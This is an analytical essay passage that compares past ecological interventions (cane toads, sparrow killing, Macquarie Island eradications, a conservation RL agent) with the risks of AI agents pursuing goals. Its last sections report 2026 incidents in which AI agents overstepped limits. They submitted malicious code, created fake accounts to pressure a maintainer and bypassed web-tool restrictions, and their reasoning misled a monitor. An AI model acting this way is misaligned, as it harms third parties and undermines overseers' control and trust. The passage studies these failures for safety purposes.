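A policy with a good average result can still do terribly in an unlucky year. Suppose that in four equally likely futures, plan A would lose 2, 2, 2 and 20 species, and plan B would lose 6, 6, 6 and 10. Plan A loses fewer species on average (6.5 against 7), but twice as many in the worst quarter of futures. Planners who fear irreversible losses might prefer B. An agent can learn to prefer B if its training concentrates on the worst outcomes, an approach called conditional value at risk.

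Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, tried this with CAPTAIN, a system that learns which areas to protect. The agent used data on 583 marine species around New Zealand to choose 17,000 map cells to protect while the simulated climate changed and random disturbances struck. The table shows how many species ended the simulation in each of four extinction-risk categories.

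| Plan | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original method, 1,000 cells at a time | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Original method, 50 cells at a time | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| New method, all outcomes | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| New method, worst 25% of outcomes | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Every trained plan did far better than no protection. Quintero Ossa and colleagues report that training on the worst outcomes brought no benefit, but their figures are mixed. That training led to fewer near-threatened and vulnerable species, but also to two endangered species instead of none. They trained each method only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

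The goal was sensible and the agent was capable, but the benefit was missing because the simulation left out the disasters that the goal was meant to guard against. It used one climate scenario and mild disturbances, and each trained plan ended with identical species counts in all ten test runs, so the worst quarter of outcomes was no worse than the average. An agency that relied on such a plan could believe it had prepared for a severe marine heatwave when its agent had never encountered one.

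Choosing 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000 was a simpler change and mattered more. It let the original method reassess more often, and no species ended up endangered. The new method's main advantage was faster training.

CAPTAIN recommends areas to protect, but Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend people to keep making the decisions, because protecting a stretch of sea involves legal, political and local interests that the simulation leaves out. The simulation's steps also do not correspond to calendar years, so planners would still have to work out how quickly to act.

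## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI agents

The table compares seven interventions that did damage with the American duck-hunting rules, which managers set again every year.

| Case | Objective | Met? | What the plan left out | Did anyone warn? | Could managers undo it? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing sparrows, China | More grain | No | Insects that sparrows eat | Yes, Zhu Xi | Mostly | A change of policy in 1960 |
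| Cane toads, Australia | Fewer beetles in sugar cane | No clear gain | Native predators | Yes, Froggatt, after the first release | No | Training predators to avoid toads |
| Rosy wolfsnail, Pacific islands | Fewer giant African snails | Apparently not | Native tree snails | Only before the later releases | No | Captive breeding |
| Opossum shrimp, Flathead Lake | Bigger kokanee | No | Competition for plankton, native trout | Nobody known | No | Catching lake trout |
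| Removing cats, Macquarie Island | Fewer seabird deaths | Yes | A substitute for the rabbit virus | The plan mentioned more rabbits | Mostly | Removing the rabbits |
| Poisoning rabbits and rodents, Macquarie Island | No rabbits, rats or mice | Yes, on the second attempt | How many birds would die | Planners expected some deaths | Partly | Stopping early, then using a virus first |
| Tamarisk beetle, United States | Less tamarisk | In some places | Fast evolution, people moving beetles | Yes, the programme's own biologists | No | Planting willows |
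| Duck-hunting rules, United States | A large long-term harvest | Probably | People who don't hunt | Managers debate it openly | Yes, in a later season | Yearly counts |

The sparrow, toad, wolfsnail and shrimp projects were meant to help farming or sport fishing, but they failed to do so and also caused damage. The theory of AI objectives mostly concerns a different failure, in which an optimizer achieves its objective and ruins whatever the objective omits. Removing Macquarie's cats comes closer to that, because seabirds benefited while rabbits stripped the hillsides. The cases are therefore better evidence of managers mispredicting results than of managers achieving a goal and regretting it. Harmful successes may be more common than these cases suggest, though, because an agency that meets its target rarely checks what else it damaged.

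Nobody can take back the toads, wolfsnails, shrimp or beetles. Similarly, someone could switch off an AI agent in a second, but that would not remove whatever it had already released.

### Did officials overrule people who foresaw the harm?

The sparrow and toad cases are the only ones in which officials overruled somebody who had foreseen most of the harm, and the toad case fits that description only loosely. Froggatt spoke up only after the first release and did not foresee the main kind of harm. Clarke, Murray and Johnson published their findings on the wolfsnail before the later releases, but there is no evidence that officials read the paper and rejected it. In Montana, nobody is known to have objected to the shrimp.

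In the other three cases, the people running the project had foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They went ahead because they thought they had a safeguard or expected the damage to be small. Macquarie's managers had a virus to control the rabbits, the tamarisk biologists expected day length to limit the beetles' spread, and the baiting team expected to kill fewer birds than it did. In these cases, testing the safeguard would have helped more than finding someone more willing to object.

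Warnings also seem more reliable in hindsight than they were at the time. Suppose that 10 of 100 releases go badly, and that critics object to 8 of those 10 and to 30 of the 90 that go well. A historian who studies only the failures finds that critics foresaw 80 percent of them. But for an official who hears an objection before a release, the chance that it is right is only 21 percent (8 of 38). That is still about twice the overall risk, and only 2 of the 62 unopposed releases go badly. At these rates, an objection is a good reason to run a trial but a weak reason to cancel the project. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because few people write about objections to releases that went well.

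### How often interventions go wrong

The most obvious objection to drawing lessons from famous failures is that they are a biased sample. Several reviews give a better idea of how interventions usually turn out.

*Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications* (Pearson, Clark and Hahn, 2022) reviewed 111 cases from around the world in which people introduced or eradicated a species for conservation. The studies reported only intended outcomes in 51 percent of cases, both intended and unintended outcomes in 26 percent, and only unintended outcomes in 10 percent. Unintended outcomes therefore appeared in 36 percent of cases, but 77 percent of the interventions achieved at least some of what people wanted. Some of the unintended effects were fairly harmless.

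*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combined 186 studies, with 665 trials, that measured biodiversity over time and compared it with a suitable case of no action. In two thirds of cases, conservation either improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. Controlling invasive species, protecting land and restoring habitat were among the actions that worked well. Slowing decline is a modest standard, since a population can meet it and still be heading for extinction. But comparing action with no action is still right for a manager who has to choose between acting and waiting.

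The most reassuring figures come from a review of American translocations, in which people move plants or animals to save a species or restore an ecosystem. Ben Novak, Ryan Phelan and Michele Weber wrote it for *Intended Consequences*, Revive & Restore's special issue of a conservation journal. They found records for 1,013 kinds of plant and animal over 125 years, and only one case, limited in extent, that caused a loss of biodiversity. Translocation also helped 14 of the 47 species and other groups that recovered enough to come off the US endangered list. The review also reports that 42 of the 3,014 organisms used for biological control worldwide, or 1.4 percent, harmed whole ecosystems.

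Revive & Restore promotes new interventions in conservation, and it calls the issue a deliberate counterweight to the habit of asking about unintended consequences. That is a reason to look closely at how the review sorts its cases. The review attributes all the other reports of harm to translocations carried out for economic or cultural reasons without conservation oversight, such as stocking fish for sport. The toads, wolfsnails and shrimp would all belong in that category. A project's purpose probably matters, because an agency that wants to protect native species has a reason to ask what an introduced species will eat. But testing and regulation improved over the same decades. All 42 harmful control organisms were first released before the 1980s, and later ones have had less time to do visible damage.

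The gap between 36 percent and one case in 1,013 also depends on what the reviewers counted. Pearson and colleagues counted any unintended outcome, however small, while Novak and colleagues looked for a loss of biodiversity. Among the 111 cases, studies that examined more of the target species' interactions reported unintended outcomes more often, so Pearson and colleagues think the true rate may be higher than 36 percent. Surveys of control organisms in New Zealand showed the same pattern.

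Estimating the risk of an AI lake manager from the toad and wolfsnail cases would therefore be much too pessimistic, though those cases still show how a project goes wrong. It's less clear which of the better rates to use instead. An agent supervised by a regulator and told to protect native fish would resemble the translocation projects, while one told to increase the catch would have the same sort of goal as the fisheries managers who stocked shrimp.

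### Most side effects are simple

In the review of 111 cases, 68 percent of the unintended outcomes were direct effects of the species that people had introduced or removed. Another 25 percent were simple indirect effects, in which a change in the target species' numbers or behaviour affects something closely linked to it. Only 7 percent came through more complex pathways. These figures give little support to popular retellings, which often present ecosystems as so complex that nobody could have known what would happen.

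Most of the well-known disasters fit this pattern too. The toads and wolfsnails did most of their damage directly, while killing sparrows and adding shrimp did harm through one intermediate step. Long chains of effects, such as from shrimp to bald eagles or from a lapsed virus to fewer albatross chicks, are more memorable but seem to be rarer.

They may not be quite as rare as 7 percent suggests, because long chains are harder to find. Suppose that researchers notice 80 percent of direct effects, 50 percent of simple indirect ones and 20 percent of complex ones. For every 100 effects that they report, the real numbers would then be

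68/0.8 = 85,  25/0.5 = 50  and  7/0.2 = 35,

and complex effects would make up 35 of 170, or about a fifth. The detection rates are guesses, but the bias almost certainly runs in this direction. Even so, most side effects would still be simple.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people could predict and reduce most unintended outcomes by vetting projects more formally. In their framework, managers map every type of interaction the target species might have in its new community. Their conclusion seems right about the kind of effect, but its size is harder to predict, as the baiting on Macquarie showed. The interactions will also always look more obvious after the event than they did before.

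Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test. Before the US government returned wolves to Yellowstone National Park, it had to publish an environmental impact statement. Doug Smith and Rolf Peterson checked 51 of the predicted outcomes and report, in the same Revive & Restore issue, that 78 percent of the predictions, or about 40, were correct. That is a good record, but wolves had lived in Yellowstone before, and a simple count gives trivial and disastrous errors equal weight.

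### Could a capable AI agent predict the food web?

If most side effects are this simple, a capable AI agent should predict many of them. In 1935 a newspaper used facts that entomologists already had to explain why toads would rarely meet Queensland's beetles. An agent that had read the same material would probably identify the problem, and embarrassment would not keep it from contradicting the sugar industry. For failures that come from misunderstanding the ecosystem, this is a strong objection to comparing these cases with AI agents.

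Ecologists also have methods that an agent could use. Clark-Wolf, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing a series of unfortunate events*, recommend qualitative models, which need only record whether each species helps or harms another, not by how much. Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001), in *Viewing Invasive Species Removal in a Whole-Ecosystem Context*, explain that removing an invader is more likely to backfire when several invaders interact, or when an invader has taken over the role of a native species that it displaced. Macquarie's cats and rabbits were interacting invaders, and the tamarisk in which flycatchers nested had taken over a native plant's role. Sometimes the order of removal also matters. *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* examines this for golden eagles and feral pigs on an island off California, where eagles were killing a critically endangered fox.

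Managers do learn from one island to the next. After they removed black rats from Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, native trees recovered. Introduced coconut palms also spread, because rats were no longer eating their seeds, and the palms make poor nesting sites for seabirds. Controlling the palms now costs more than $2.2 million, and would have cost less if it had started before the eradication. *An invasive appetite*, a study of what house mice eat on Sand Island, uses that experience to forecast that several introduced plants will spread there once the mice are gone, unless managers control the plants first.

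An agent's ability to predict also depends on what people have measured. LOVE, short for Learning Outcomes Via Experiments, is a machine-learning method that works without a theory of how species interact. Researchers combine species at random, wait, count what survives and train a model on the results. After 89 such experiments, the model predicted the outcome of new combinations with an average error of 0.5 to 3.4 percent across ten datasets. When the researchers used it to pick the best actions for a goal, such as removing an unwanted species, it identified 94 to 99 percent of the good ones.

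It was much worse at ruling out actions that would not serve the goal, correctly rejecting between 10 and 84 percent of them depending on the task. That figure matters most to someone choosing a single permanent release, and nobody can run 89 random introductions in Flathead Lake to train a model for that choice. An agent could reason from the evidence far better than people and still lack the counts it needs, as China's planners did with sparrows.

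Some of the surprises had little to do with food webs. The tamarisk beetle evolved a new response to day length, and a county government transported beetles to a river where flycatchers nested. A good agent might assign a probability to such events, which would be an improvement, but it would have to predict politics as well as ecology.

Better forecasts also don't settle which goal an agent should pursue. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* cites a review of 87 introduced marine species with large effects on biodiversity or on people. Of these, 17 had only negative effects, 7 had only positive effects, and 63 (72 percent) had both. Even an agent that could predict all these effects perfectly would need people to tell it which benefits to give up.

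Using the same AI model in many places would also change how mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 lakes each have a 1 percent chance of a disastrous decision. If separate managers make independent mistakes, about 10 lakes suffer, and almost never more than 25. If one AI model runs all the lakes and every copy shares the same error, the average is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance of losing no lakes and a 1 percent chance of losing all 1,000. Fisheries managers took an unnecessary risk of this kind when they stocked shrimp in more than 100 lakes, largely because of the results at Kootenay Lake.

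### The cost of doing nothing

Despite these failures, intervening can still be better than leaving an ecosystem alone, because many ecosystems are already losing species. Macquarie's cats would have kept killing petrels while managers waited for a perfect plan. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* reports that programmes against introduced cats and foxes in Australia are now producing major gains for native wildlife. The paper replies to researchers who doubted that those predators had caused the country's mammal extinctions, and it warns that flawed doubts could halt the programmes.

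In *Intended Consequences*, Evelyn Brister, Britt Holbrook and Megan Palmer write that conservationists suffer from an "ethos of restraint", a habit of preferring caution or inaction, particularly towards biotechnology. The three would rather decide case by case how much caution is warranted. This is hard to disagree with as a principle, and Langhammer and colleagues' results support it.

It matters, though, whether waiting would teach the manager anything. Suppose that releasing an insect against a lake weed has an 80 percent chance of improving the lake by 50 points and a 20 percent chance of costing it 150. Releasing the insect now is worth

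0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10

points on average, which beats doing nothing. But suppose a two-year quarantine trial would reveal which result to expect, and the delay would use up 10 of the 50 points. Then the manager releases the insect only if the trial goes well, and the plan is worth

0.8 × (50 − 10) = 32.

The trial is the better choice unless the delay takes away more than 37.5 of the 50 points. It might well do so if the weed were about to wipe out the lake's last native plants. Managers have much less reason to wait before taking an action they can reverse, such as closing a bay to boats, because they can watch the results and stop if necessary.

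The example assumes that people agree on the points. Kathleen Barnhill-Dilling and Jason Delborne, writing in the same issue, point out that talk of intended consequences leaves open whose intentions count. Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris object to the phrase "ecological integrity", which people often use to defend leaving nature alone. They argue that ecosystems change too much to have integrity. They think the phrase usually stands in for diversity, complexity or attachment to a familiar place, and that people should name the one they mean. This advice would help anyone writing instructions for an agent, because checking whether it has preserved a lake's integrity is no easier than checking whether it has looked after the lake.

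### Do AI agents stop at a restriction?

An AI agent would have the job of the officials who chose the toads, snails and shrimp. Unlike the animals, those officials planned, and some of them worked to get past restrictions, as Queensland's Bureau did when it lobbied against the ban on releasing toads. Experiments can test whether AI agents stop when a limit blocks their goal. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence, though all of it comes from computer tasks.

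In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no resulting real-world harm.

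Axios reported that the institute had not told these agents to avoid the internet. The testers had also not forbidden them to manipulate people because, as Cyber Daily quotes the institute, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The exercise was misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents to look elsewhere. The incident therefore mainly shows what happened when agents could not reach a goal by the expected route and nobody had written down the obvious limits. A human contractor would probably have known not to harass a stranger without being told. An environmental goal also leaves many such limits unstated.

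Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. In the resource games, too, some models gave the right answer about sustainable use and then emptied the pool.

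In other incidents, the agent had actually run into limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In another, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. The other two were exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

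Clearer limits seem to help. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the task. When the researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

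The assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic describes the problem as recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm, combined with a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This makes the models more like past officials than they would be if they had been scheming. Queensland's entomologists were also trying to achieve a set goal, saving the sugar crop, and they too had reasons to believe what suited the project.

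A line of AI models can improve quickly, unlike a toad population. In a simulated version of the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do outside a test.

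How alarming the incidents seem depends on the number of cases they are compared with, as it does with released species. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. In the British exercise, which combined internet access with weak safeguards and an apparently impossible task, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five.

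Environmental instructions could easily give an agent an impossible task. In the invented lake, the permitted actions could raise the fishing score only to 6, but the target range began at 8, so an agent given both the limits and the range could not reach its goal by permitted means. The cyber incidents are a reason to worry about what it would try next, although an agent adjusting catch limits has less encouragement to attack anything than one in a hacking exercise. The designer would need to check that the goal was achievable and make reporting failure an acceptable result.

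An agent's own account of its work would not be enough to check on it. At a lake, for example, someone other than the agent would have to count the birds. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements. When it tested a new automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning misled the monitor as well. Claude had not tried to hide any evidence, whereas Chinese officials in 1959 knowingly inflated their harvest figures, but in both cases the people in charge were misled because they relied on reports from those doing the work.
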